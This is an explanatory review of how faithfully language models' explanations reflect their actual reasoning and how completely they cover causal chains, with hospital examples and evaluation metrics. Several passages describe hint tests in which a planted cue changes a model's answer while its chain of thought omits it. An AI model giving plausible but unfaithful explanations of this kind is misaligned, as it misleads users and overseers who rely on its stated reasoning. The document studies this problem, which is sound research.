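# Missing Steps in Language Models' Explanations: Faithfulness, Causal Coverage and How to Improve Them

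## What a language model's explanation is, and when it counts as faithful

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next from the text so far. When a user asks for the reason behind an answer, the model writes an explanation, also called a rationale, of why the answer is right or why some event happened. Explanations are usually fluent and often true, but they can leave out the events that connect a cause to its outcome, or the influence that actually determined the model's answer. Readers can't easily notice either gap.

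A hospital example helps to distinguish the two gaps. A clerk enters a patient's dose of a blood-pressure drug as ten times the correct amount. The pharmacy label shows the same dose, and a nurse gives it to the patient. The patient's blood pressure falls, and the patient faints on standing up and breaks a hip.

Suppose a model's explanation of the injury is "The hip broke because of a clerical error." The sentence is true, but it leaves out the steps between the error and the broken hip, which are the label, the nurse, the drop in blood pressure and the faint. A hospital that relied on this explanation would supervise its clerks more closely but change nothing in the pharmacy or the ward.

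### Two questions about one explanation

An explanation's causal coverage is how much of the story's causal chain it includes, which we can judge by comparing the explanation with the story. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reveals what made the model answer as it did. Judging faithfulness requires facts about the model.

An explanation can cover every causal step and still be unfaithful. Suppose a model must choose among four possible causes of a broken hip, and the prompt contains the stray line "The consultant thinks the answer is C." Without the line, the model picks B, a wet floor. With it, the model picks C, the clerical error, and then lists all six events in the correct order. The explanation has complete coverage but omits the consultant's opinion, which changed the answer. An explanation can also be faithful but lack coverage. If the model writes "I chose C because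 the consultant recommends it", it accurately reports what changed its answer but doesn't explain how the hip broke.

Researchers now study coverage as a separate task. In *From Cause to Effect*, Ghermi, Kalogeiton and Laptev (2026) gave video models a start event and an end event and had them write the events in between. The models often omitted key events or invented new ones. The study's scores compare a model's chain of events with a reference chain, so they give no evidence about why the model wrote what it did.

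People confuse the two questions partly because "faithful" has more than one meaning. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that many researchers use the word for output that agrees with the user's input. By that definition, the one-line answer about the clerk is faithful, since it contradicts nothing in the story. Here, faithfulness concerns the process behind the answer, and it is harder to check than coverage. Every model's coverage can be graded against the same list of six events, but an influence that changes one model's answer may have no effect on another's. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that nobody can therefore write the correct explanations once and reuse them for every model.

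### How a model comes to write an explanation

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Each token can therefore depend only on the tokens before it.

Training on large amounts of text produces a model that continues passages, which is not the same as answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only this first stage of training. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied the right name and then moved on to the governor of Florida, gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

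Developers then use two further kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce example texts token by token, such as questions with good answers. They can include explanations written by people to teach the model to explain. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes texts, each text receives a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from a simple program that checks whether the final answer is correct. Neither method, in its usual form, compares the explanation with the computation that produced the answer.

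A model may write its explanation before or after its answer. Reasoning text written before the answer is called a *chain of thought*, and an explanation written after it is called *post-hoc*. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that a large model would write a chain of thought if the prompt included a few worked examples, and that it then solved many more word problems. They chose the name partly to distinguish this text from explanations, which usually came after the answer. When they moved the reasoning to after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning at all. This is unsurprising, because text written after the answer cannot affect it. Since then, developers have trained "reasoning models" that write a chain of thought without being prompted to.

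Text that comes before an answer did not necessarily shape it. Wei and colleagues described the chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", which is the phrase later readers have tended to remember, but added in the same sentence that fully characterising the computation behind an answer was still an open question.

### Plausible and faithful

The standard definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece that brought together terms already in scattered use. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. The paper's first example is a system that makes a decision and passes it to a separate text generator, trained on human-written explanations, to justify it. The justification will probably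 sound good, but nothing in the design makes it reflect how the system reached the decision.

Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge would trust it without good reason.

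They also argue that human judges cannot grade faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation. Helping people make better decisions does not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its output is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by trusting the outputs with highlighted words, although the highlights have no connection with how the system works. In the hospital case, a doctor could grade an explanation for coverage, but the doctor's approval would not be evidence about the stray line in the prompt.

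Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation loses information by simplifying the process it describes, so someone who looks hard enough can always find an input on which the explanation does not match the process. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to know how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs.

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) further divide faithfulness into two kinds. An explanation has *explanatory faithfulness* if it reflects the model's decision process, and *causal faithfulness* if the answer also depends on the text. A post-hoc explanation can meet only the explanatory standard, because the model has already given its answer. A chain of thought could in principle meet both, but Siegel and colleagues give reasons for measuring them separately. A capable model may not need the written steps,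 in which case its answer will not depend on them, however well they describe the decision. A model might also come to use ordinary words in a private sense, so that deleting a sentence changes the answer even though a person would learn nothing from reading it.

Researchers' tests still divide along this line. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, distinguish tests of whether the answer depends on the chain from tests of whether the chain discloses influential parts of the prompt. Their own measure tests whether each step in the chain draws on the earlier steps that the text presents as its support.

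### Four requirements

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), has the fullest recent checklist for faithfulness. By its criteria, a chain of thought is a faithful explanation only if it has causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness.

*Causal relevance* is a property of a single step. If we replace a step with its negation and the model still gives the same answer, the step was not causally relevant. In the hospital story, we would change "the nurse gave the dose" to "the nurse withheld the dose" and check whether the model still blames the clerk.

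*Causal dependence* requires the conclusion to rest on the reasoning as written. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm. Someone adds a false line to the prompt that gives the sum of the sides as 32. The model may apply Pythagoras's theorem correctly, then copy 32 as its answer without mentioning the added line.

*Completeness* means that the chain discloses every critical cause of the answer. A chain fails this standard if it omits one, as in the example of the hospital consultant. Barez and colleagues do not require the chain to describe every internal operation.

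They use *soundness* to mean that the reasoning is correct by the relevant standard, such as logic or law. This property fits poorly with the other three. They grant that it is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but then call all four properties jointly necessary. Suppose a model arrives at "clerical error" through the mistaken idea that the drug makes bones brittle, and writes that idea down. The explanation contains a medical error but accurately describes how the model reached its answer. It is faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, and that seems the better verdict, because faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is good.

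From here on, *unsoundness* instead means citing influences that had no effect on the answer. This is the opposite of omission, and a definition of faithfulness needs to account for both faults. Siegel and colleagues observe that a model could avoid every omission by copying out its whole input as the explanation, which would be useless. For the same reason, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines a faithful model as one whose explanations often cite concepts with large effects on its answers and seldom cite those with negligible effects.

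In a story from Cheah and colleagues, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model judges that Jordan wants to help. Suppose that adding the word "secretly" makes the model judge instead that Jordan wants to take the credit. An explanation of the new judgement that leaves out "secretly" has an omission. If the judgement had stayed the same, an explanation that cited "secretly" as a reason would be unsound. An explanation is faithful on this point if it cites the word when the word changed the judgement, or leaves it out when the word made no difference.

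Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute that an omission makes an explanation unfaithful. They object to hint tests, which plant a cue in the prompt and look for it in the explanation, because a model computes along many paths at once and any account of this in sentences has to compress it. They argue that a chain of thought that omits the cue may be incomplete and still reflect real reasoning. The objection has some merit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise distinguishes chains that assert a wrong cause from chains that omit an important part of the decision, and an omission does not mislead in the same way as a false claim.

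The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues also allow compression, so the dispute is about which omissions are critical. Zaman and Srivastava's practical standard is that an outsider should be able to reproduce the model's answer from the explanation, and they note that a chain can meet it without mentioning the cue. The hospital example shows the limit of that standard. A reader given only the six events would correctly predict answer C, but would also predict C after the consultant's line was removed, and would then be wrong. Such an omission matters to anyone who wants to know what the model will do next time, whatever the omission is called.

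### How much rests on the chain being true

Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, and the chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead". If engineers believe the chain of thought, they will look for a fault in detection, when the fault is in classification.

To find out how common such reliance is, they collected 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods dating from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort excerpts into five levels. The level depended on which of a paper's claims would be false if chains of thought did not reflect the model's computation. In 18.6% of the papers, part of the method would fail, such as a procedure that diagnoses a model's errors by reading its chains. In another 3.1%, an argument about safety or deployment would fail. In total, 21.7% of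 the papers made central claims that depended on the chain accurately describing the model's computation.

That figure is probably too high. One of the researchers classified 100 of the papers by hand, without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two agreed to within one level on 80%. But the researcher rejected ten papers that GPT-4o had placed in the top two levels, mostly because they used chains of thought as part of their method and made no explicit claim about interpretability. If the sample was representative, GPT-4o had placed about 22 of the 100 papers in those levels, so the researcher rejected nearly half of them. The true share could be closer to 12%, plus any papers GPT-4o missed.

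The researchers found heavier reliance in three high-stakes fields, which they checked more closely and partly by hand. It appeared in 14 of 35 papers in medicine, 14 of 37 on autonomous robots, and 3 of 13 in law and finance. These groups are small, but in medicine and robotics a wrong account of a machine's decision can injure someone.

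## What a complete explanation of a multi-stage story contains

Before measuring causal coverage, researchers must decide which events an explanation has to state. Psychologists developed a way to do this in the 1980s while studying how people understand and remember stories.

### The causal network of a story

Tom Trabasso, Paul van den Broek and other psychologists proposed that readers understand a story by finding causal links from its opening to its outcome. To map these links, a researcher divides the story into short statements, each describing an event or state, and tests pairs of them. One event or state caused another if, in the circumstances of the story, the second would not have happened without the first. Fletcher and Bloom (1988), in *Causal Reasoning in the Comprehension of Simple Narrative Texts*, call this test "necessity in the circumstances", a criterion they take from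 the philosopher J. L. Mackie.

The words "in the circumstances" limit necessity to the story being explained. In the hospital story, the overdose was necessary because nothing else would have made the patient faint, even though people can faint without an overdose.

In one of Fletcher and Bloom's stories, a farmer wants to get a stubborn donkey into a barn. He drops a stone on his cat's tail, the angry cat scratches the dog, the dog barks, and the barking frightens the donkey into the barn. The researcher draws an arrow from one statement to another if the second event would not have happened without the first. Without the stone, the cat would not have been angry, and without the anger, it would not have scratched the dog. The arrows form a network, since an event can have several causes and effects, and a causal chain is a path through the network from the opening to the outcome. The donkey's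 later refusal to leave the barn is not part of this chain because it does not help explain how the donkey got in.

On its own, the necessity test also lets in background conditions, such as the hospital's existence. *Different kinds of causality in event cognition* (Parra and Radvansky, 2026) uses four criteria from van den Broek. The first event must come before the second, still be in operation when the second happens, and be at least partly necessary and at least partly sufficient for it. In one of the paper's stories, a woman puts out cat food and her cat comes in at the sound. She put out the food first, the noise was still going on when the cat moved, the cat would not have come without the noise, and the noise was enough to bring the cat.

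Applying these criteria takes judgement. In the same story, Parra and Radvansky count the children being at school as sufficient "to allow" their mother to pick them up, which is a much weaker sense of "sufficient" than in the cat example.

### What readers remember and consider important

Fletcher and Bloom had 48 students read eight short stories and write down what they remembered of four. Whether an idea belonged to the causal chain accounted for 24% of the variation in how often students recalled it, and the number of causal links involving its event accounted for 22%. Because these two measures overlap, a model combining them with links between ideas that mention the same person or thing accounted for only 27%. Those shared mentions alone accounted for 2%. The results confirmed Trabasso and van den Broek's 1985 findings.

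*Predicting memory from the network structure of naturalistic events* (Lee and Chen, 2022) reports the same effect with films. Fifteen people watched ten short films in a brain scanner and then retold them, and independent coders judged which events in each film were causally related. The more strongly an event was connected to others, the more likely people were to recall it, with a correlation of 0.29. An online experiment with 393 people and ten new films gave a similar result.

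Causal links also affect what people consider important. Lee and Chen cite earlier studies in which the number of causal links a statement had predicted how important readers judged it to be and whether they took it to be part of the gist. *Causal networks versus goal hierarchies in summarizing text* (van den Broek and Trabasso, 1986) found that people's summaries more often included statements that were on the causal chain or had many causal links. The study also turned some characters' main goals into subordinate ones, which made people less likely to mention a goal only if the change also altered the goal's causal role.

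These findings support using the causal chain as a guide to what people want from an explanation of a story, but we can't decide which events the explanation must include from what people remember. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in recall. Parra and Radvansky also reanalysed three earlier studies and found that memory for an event depended much more on how many consequences it had than on how many causes. They suggest that each new consequence reminds people of the earlier event. An event with a single consequence, such as the patient's faint, may therefore be easy to forget even though the explanation makes no sense without it.

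### Four kinds of causal link

Hu and Walker (2017), in *Inferring Narrative Causality between Event Pairs in Films*, collected pairs of causally related events from the scene descriptions of 955 films. They used four kinds of causal link from the psychological literature, and scenes from *The Lord of the Rings* illustrate all four.

In a *physical* link, one event physically causes another, as when Pippin pushes Frodo, who stumbles and falls. In a *motivational* link, someone does one thing in order to achieve another. For example, Gandalf stoops to avoid hitting his head on a low ceiling. A *psychological* link leads to an emotion, as when Gandalf looks around his friend's house and enjoys its familiarity. An *enabling* link only creates the conditions for what follows. For example, Gandalf turns and knocks his head on a light. He did not turn in order to hit the light, and he could have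 avoided it by taking more care.

All four count as causal under the necessity test, although Hu and Walker describe enabling links as weak. An explanation that gave only physical causes would miss much of the hospital story. The overdose physically lowered the patient's blood pressure, but the label gave the nurse a reason to administer that amount.

Whether that last link is motivational depends on the definition. Ghermi and colleagues sorted the causal chains in their videos into Hu and Walker's four kinds, but they define a motivational link as one where the first event supplies the goal or reason for the second. The link fits that definition because the label supplied the reason for the overdose. It doesn't fit Hu and Walker's definition, which requires the first event to happen for the sake of the second, because nobody printed the label to cause an overdose. Results for "motivational"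 chains may therefore not be comparable between the two papers.

### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Causal links also differ in strength. In *The Mental Representation of Narrative Texts as Networks*, Tapiero, van den Broek and Quintana (2002) asked people to rate links between sentences from stories. The ratings varied with how necessary and how sufficient the cause was, and with how far apart the two sentences were in the text.

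One event can be necessary for another without being sufficient for it. *The role of causal discourse structure in narrative writing* (van den Broek, Linzie and colleagues, 2000) calls one event sufficient for another if the second is likely to follow in the circumstances of the story. In its example, Jimmy walks through a doorway, which is sufficient for him to be outside the room. Walking through the doorway is necessary for him to slam the door behind him, but not sufficient, since he might have left it open.

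The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned both ideas into probabilities. Let C be 1 if the cause happened and 0 if it did not, and let E be the same for the effect. Let E with the subscript C=0 stand for what would have happened to the effect if someone had prevented the cause. The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are then:

$$PN = P(E_{C=0} = 0 \mid C = 1,\ E = 1)$$

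$$PS = P(E_{C=1} = 1 \mid C = 0,\ E = 0)$$

PN is the chance that, when both the cause and the effect happened, the effect would not have happened without the cause. PS is the chance that, when neither happened, introducing the cause would have produced the effect.

Suppose 100 patients receive the overdose and faint, and 95 of them would not have fainted on the correct dose. PN is then 0.95. Suppose also that 100 patients receive the correct dose and do not faint, and 40 of them would have fainted on the overdose. PS is then 0.40. The overdose is therefore a very good explanation of a faint that has already happened but a poor basis for predicting one. Researchers have to estimate both figures because nobody can test both doses on the same patient at the same moment.

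A language model is easier to rerun. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply the two probabilities to the steps a model writes before its answer. They treat sufficiency as a property of the whole chain, which counts as sufficient if it leads to the correct answer. They then test each step of a sufficient chain for necessity. The procedure removes the step, and a model writes a different one in its place and continues from there. After *k* such attempts, the step receives this score:

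$$\text{score} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} V_i$$

Here V is a checking model's verdict on each rewritten chain, based on the chain's coherence, logic and answer. If only one of four rewritten chains passes, the step scores 0.75. If all four pass, the step scores 0 and the procedure deletes it.

On GSM-8k, a set of school maths problems, this pruning cut Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct's average chain from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. Chains shrank less on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, from 3.7 steps to 3.0, while accuracy rose from 69.7% to 74.5%. On hard competition problems, DeepSeek-V3's chains went from about 120 steps to 97, and accuracy stayed at 25%.

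The accuracy gains are weaker evidence than they look, because the pruning procedure has access to the correct answers. A fairer test is whether models do better after learning from pruned chains. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three small reasoning models on 1,229 pruned chains and compared the results with fine-tuning on the unpruned versions. Training on pruned chains led to fewer steps in every comparison, but its effect on accuracy was mixed. On MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview scored 91.7% after training on pruned chains and 82.8% after training on unpruned ones, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 78.2% and 81.6% respectively.

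A reader may need a step that the model can skip. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with the sum 99² + 99 + 1. One person might first work out that 99² is 9,801, while another might notice that 99² + 99 equals 99 × 100. Both reach 9,901, so neither step is strictly necessary, but an explanation has to include one of them. A capable model might skip both and write only the answer.

Stories with a backup cause raise the same difficulty. Suppose the clerk's figure had also appeared on the nurse's tablet. A correct label might then have made no difference, so the label would fail the necessity test even if it was what the nurse actually read. Here the person compiling the list of events has to trace what actually happened.

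### Causal coverage of the hospital story

The hospital story has no backup cause. The question "How did the clerk's error lead to a broken hip?" includes the first and last events, so the four events between them are left to test.

| Intermediate event | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|
| The pharmacy label showed ten times the correct dose | The nurse would have given the correct dose |
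| The nurse gave that dose | The excess drug would not have entered the patient's body |
| The patient's blood pressure fell | The patient would not have fainted on standing up |
| The patient fainted on standing up | The patient would not have fallen and broken a hip |

All four events pass. Causal coverage is the number of these necessary intermediate events that an explanation states, divided by the total number.

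"The hip broke because of a clerical error" includes none of the four intermediate steps, so its coverage is 0%. A second explanation might read "Because of a clerical error, the nurse gave ten times the correct dose, and the patient fainted and broke a hip." It includes two of the steps, the nurse's action and the faint, so its coverage is 50%. A third might read "The clerk's error went onto the pharmacy label, and the nurse gave the dose shown. The patient's blood pressure fell, and the patient fainted on standing up and broke a hip." It includes all four steps, so its coverage is 100%.

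Coverage measures only what an explanation leaves out, so adding the patient's room number, or an invented quarrel between the nurse and the clerk, would not lower the score. Ghermi and colleagues guard against padding by requiring a chain to be minimal, meaning the smallest set of events that is causally sufficient.

### Choosing the list of events

The score also depends on how finely we divide the story. If we separated standing up from fainting and added the fall to the floor, there would be six intermediate events, and the second explanation would cover two of them, or 33%. If we instead merged the label and the nurse into "the patient received an overdose", and the blood pressure and the faint into "the drug made the patient faint", the same explanation would cover both events, or 100%. Percentages are comparable only if they are based on the same list of events. Ghermi and colleagues'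 rule that each event should be a single action limits how we can divide the story, but people can still disagree about what counts as one action.

A story may also have more than one valid chain. A safety inspector might explain that the computer accepted an implausible dose, the pharmacist did not query it, and nobody measured the patient's blood pressure before the patient got up. Each failure could pass the necessity test, and the inspector's account might be the most useful of all, but it would score 0 out of 4 on the list above. Ghermi and colleagues accept that several explanations of the same events may be valid. This possibility complicates any automatic score based on a single reference chain.

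Disagreement between coders can be useful. Lee and Chen set the strength of each causal link to the share of coders who recognised it. A coverage score could similarly give more weight to events that most coders consider necessary, so that one person's doubtful choice would have less effect.

### When leaving out an event does harm

People often shorten causal chains. Giora and Shen (1994), in *Degrees of narrativity*, give the example of a snake that bites a farmer's son, who dies as a result. People typically summarise this as "The snake killed the farmer's son." This summary leaves out the bite, but nearly everyone will assume it.

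Van den Broek and colleagues asked 30 students to continue a story at 16 points to see what writers choose to state. Of the 480 continuations, 409 described a consequence of the preceding sentence. Only 7 of those described an event for which the earlier event was sufficient but not necessary. The researchers connect the rarity of these continuations with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should be informative, since a continuation of this kind adds only what readers could have worked out.

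However, the evidence that writers avoid the obvious is limited. In another 181 continuations, the earlier event was both necessary and sufficient, so readers could have predicted many of these too. The students were also continuing a story rather than explaining one.

Readers often fill a gap without noticing. In another of the study's stories, Kate's oven will not heat up, and one student wrote a next sentence in which Kate fetches a set of tools. Readers infer that she means to repair the oven because they know what tools are for. They have no comparable knowledge of a model's computation, so brevity is a weaker justification for leaving out steps when a model describes its own reasoning.

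Leaving out an event is harmless if the intended reader would fill the gap with what happened and does not need it pointed out in order to act. The second hospital explanation leaves out the fall in blood pressure and the label, and each omission lowers its score by 25 percentage points. A doctor who knows what the drug does will infer the fall in blood pressure. But even a doctor could reasonably assume that the label was correct and that the nurse misread it. The hospital might then retrain the nurse and leave the pharmacy's procedures unchanged.

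## Why similarity scores overlook a missing step

To measure causal coverage, someone has to list the necessary events of every story. Researchers more often use a formula to score how similar a model's text is to a reference text. This takes little effort and works for any topic, but an explanation that skips a step can score higher than a complete one that is worded differently from the reference.

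### Word overlap

The simplest scores count shared words. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) describes the main ones. ROUGE-1, from research on summaries, is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the text being scored. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. METEOR also matches different forms of a word, such as "run" and "running", and synonyms.

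We can score the hospital story by hand, using the complete explanation from the previous section as the reference: "The clerk's error went onto the pharmacy label, and the nurse gave the dose shown. The patient's blood pressure fell, and the patient fainted on standing up and broke a hip." The reference has 31 words, and each can be matched only once.

| Explanation | Necessary events stated | Reference words matched | ROUGE-1 |
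|---|---|---|---|
| "After the clerk's error, the nurse gave the wrong dose. The patient's blood pressure fell, and the patient fainted on standing up and broke a hip." | 3 of 4 | 24 of 31 | 77% |
| "The pharmacy sticker repeated a clerical mistake, so a nurse administered the overdose. This made the patient hypotensive, causing a blackout on rising and a fractured hip." | 4 of 4 | 10 of 31 | 32% |

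ROUGE-L gives the same two percentages. The top explanation leaves out the pharmacy label but scores more than twice as high as the complete explanation. METEOR would probably narrow the difference by matching "mistake" with "error", but it would treat the missing label like any other few missing words.

### Embedding similarity

Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to recognise paraphrases. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". Two word-matching scores, METEOR and BLEU, are higher for "people like visiting places abroad" than for "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second sentence means the same as the reference.

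BERTScore compares embeddings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a token, and tokens with similar meanings in context tend to have similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. BERTScore finds the closest match for each reference token and averages the results:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{j}\ \cos(x_i, \hat{x}_j)$$

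Here *x* is the reference, *x̂* is the text being scored, *n* is the number of tokens in the reference, and cos is the cosine similarity of reference token *i* and scored token *j*. This average is the recall. Precision is the same calculation starting from the tokens of the scored text, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

The complete paraphrase would do much better on this score, but the gapped explanation would still do well. Suppose its 24 shared words have an average similarity of 0.95 to their matches. The other seven words of the reference, including "pharmacy" and "label", have no exact match, but the formula pairs each with the closest token. If those pairs average 0.60, recall is 0.87. The missing event lowers the score very little because a missing word almost never scores zero.

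Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues rescale them against the average score of randomly paired sentences. This makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change the ranking of systems. They also offer a version that gives rare words more weight. This version would penalise the missing label more if the word "label" were rare in the test set, regardless of the label's role in the story.

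These scores may also be a poor measure of quality when a model has to fill a gap in a story. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, removed one to three consecutive sentences from stories, news reports and encyclopedia articles, and had 20 language models fill the resulting 9,142 gaps. GPT-4.1-mini rated the results for five qualities, including consistency with the story and informativeness. The researchers compared these ratings with automatic scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was between 0.02 and 0.05 for BERTScore, and no automatic score had a tau above 0.14.

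That is weak evidence about missing steps in particular. Many different sentences can fill a gap well, so a good answer need not resemble the original. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings also agreed only moderately with those of two human raters, and none of the five qualities rated was whether the answer covered a list of events.

### Events between a start and an end

Ghermi, Kalogeiton and Laptev's video task comes closer to testing for missing steps. The model is given a start and an end, and writes the events between them. In one example, the start is a selfie and the end is a hiking stick hitting a groundhog.

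Ghermi and colleagues built two test sets. SF20K-CC has 205 chains from 20 short films without dialogue. CMD-CC has 1,031 chains from two-minute film clips, with about six events per chain on average. The researchers made the reference chains from audio descriptions, which are written accounts of what happens on screen. A language model turned these into a graph of causes and effects, and the researchers extracted chains from the graph. People checked the test sets.

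One failure resembles the missing pharmacy label. In the film, a rescue worker's skis hit a helicopter's propellers, and the helicopter falls from a mountain. GPT-4.1-mini missed the collision and wrote that the helicopter took off and flew towards the mountain, which is plausible and on topic but doesn't explain the crash.

### SODA-Embedding

Ghermi and colleagues' similarity score, SODA-Embedding, compares whole events rather than single words. It embeds each event in the model's chain and the reference chain, then computes the cosine similarity between every event in one and every event in the other. It then selects the set of pairs with the highest total similarity while keeping both chains in order. If the reference puts the overdose before the faint and the model reverses them, only one of those events can be paired with its counterpart.

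The algorithm builds the alignment one cell at a time. Let *S* be the similarity of model event *i* and reference event *j*, and let *D* be the best total so far:

$$D_{i,j} = \max\left(D_{i-1,j-1} + S_{i,j},\ \ D_{i-1,j},\ \ D_{i,j-1}\right)$$

The three options are to pair the two events, skip the model's event, or skip the reference event. If the final total is *T*, the model's chain has *m* events and the reference has *n*, then:

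$$\text{precision} = \frac{T}{m} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{T}{n} \qquad F1 = \frac{2T}{m+n}$$

The hospital story has four intermediate events. The table below applies the formula to three possible chains, with similarities chosen for illustration.

| Model's chain | Assumed similarities | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four events, in different words | 0.80 each | 80% |
| Three events in nearly the reference's words, label missing | 0.95 each | 81% |
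| The same three, with "the pharmacy prepared the drug" in place of the label | 0.95 each, and 0.50 for the replacement | 84% |

The chain with the missing step scores slightly higher than the complete one, and adding a vague filler event raises its score further. Ghermi and colleagues tell each model how many events to write, so a model that misses an event has to put something else in the chain, as GPT-4.1-mini did with the helicopter.

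### Causal-QA

Causal-QA tests whether a chain contains particular facts. A separate language model, called the reader, answers multiple-choice questions about the story, but it sees only the chain that the tested model wrote. The score is the percentage of questions the reader gets right.

For the hospital story, a question might be "Why did the nurse give ten times the correct dose?" The options could be that the label showed that dose, that the nurse misread the label, that a doctor asked for it, that the patient asked for it, or that the chain does not give enough information to answer. Every question in Causal-QA includes that last option. The wrong answers follow set patterns, such as naming the wrong person or reversing the order of events. A careful reader given an explanation that leaves out the label would choose the last option and score zero on the question.

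A language model drafts six to ten questions for each reference chain. The reader, a small model called Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then attempts them under three conditions, and a question has to pass all three tests:

- The reader answers correctly when it sees the full reference chain. This removes badly written questions.
- It fails to choose the correct answer when it sees no context. This removes questions that general knowledge can answer.
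- It also fails when it sees only the start and end events. "What did the patient break?" would fail this test, because the end event contains the answer.

The reader attempts each question several times and the majority answer counts, so a lucky guess is less likely to decide the outcome. On CMD-CC, 2,001 questions remained after filtering, or about two per chain. Causal-QA therefore checks only a sample of each chain's events, and a chain can omit an event without lowering its score if no question depends on it.

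### How well the two scores hold up

To validate SODA-Embedding, Ghermi and colleagues showed three people 256 pairs of model-written chains alongside the reference and asked which chain in each pair was better. SODA-Embedding matched the majority's choice on 79.2% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The word-overlap scores matched it on 61.8% (METEOR) to 72.0% (ROUGE-L) of pairs.

Most of this advantage comes from the embeddings. Keeping the alignment but comparing events with METEOR lowered agreement to 66.1%. BERTScore reached 77.3% without aligning events, a difference of only about five pairs from SODA-Embedding.

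They also damaged chains on purpose to check whether the score fell. When they replaced one event in a chain with a random one, the score fell in 87% of cases. They did not delete an event, which would have been the most direct test of whether the score detects a missing step.

Two people answered 150 of the Causal-QA questions with the full reference chain in front of them and got 94.2% right on average, which is good evidence that the questions have clear answers. But the researchers did not check whether people prefer chains with higher Causal-QA scores, although they had done so for SODA-Embedding.

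Systems ranked similarly when Ghermi and colleagues replaced the reader with larger models, including two from other developers, with at least 85% of pairs of systems staying in the same order. But a much smaller reader, with half a billion parameters, ranked systems almost at random on the silent films. The scores are therefore better for comparing systems than for measuring how much a chain explains in absolute terms.

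### What untrained models scored

These are the results on CMD-CC for models that had no special training for the task. All the video models also received the subtitles.

| System | SODA-Embedding | Causal-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Reference chains shuffled between clips | 35.6 | 13.0 |
| Text model given only the start and end events | 45.6 | 7.5 |
| Text model also given the subtitles | 52.9 | 20.8 |
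| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.6 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking version | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| Two stages: describe the clip, then write the chain | 45.9 | 8.5 |
| Two stages: build a causal graph, then write the chain | 47.4 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47.9 | 29.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-lite | 61.6 | 26.4 |

A model given the start and end events but not the film scored 45.6 for similarity, only nine points below Qwen3.5-9B, which was given the whole clip. The two events are enough to guess what kind of thing happened between them, and a plausible guess resembles the truth. The same guesses scored only 7.5 on Causal-QA. This is below the 20 expected from random choice among five options because the filters had removed questions that the reader could answer from the start and end events, and because the reader can decline to choose a cause.

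The two scores diverge most clearly for GPT-5.4-mini. Its similarity score is barely above that of blind guessing, but its chains let the reader answer almost four times as many questions. The thinking version of Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons at length before it answers, also did better on Causal-QA than the ordinary version but much worse on similarity. Ghermi and colleagues attribute the lower similarity to wordy output that strays from the reference. Anyone choosing between the versions by similarity alone would pick the one whose chains contain fewer of the tested facts. The researchers found a similar conflict between the scores when they fine-tuned models.

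The two-stage systems did little better than guessing on either score. Ghermi and colleagues think a written description loses visual details that the chain depends on.

A text model given the subtitles but no images came within two points of Qwen3.5-9B on both scores, so CMD-CC measures in large part how well models use dialogue. On the silent films, Qwen3.5-9B led the text model by more, scoring 52.7 to 45.0 on similarity and 16.5 to 11.6 on Causal-QA.

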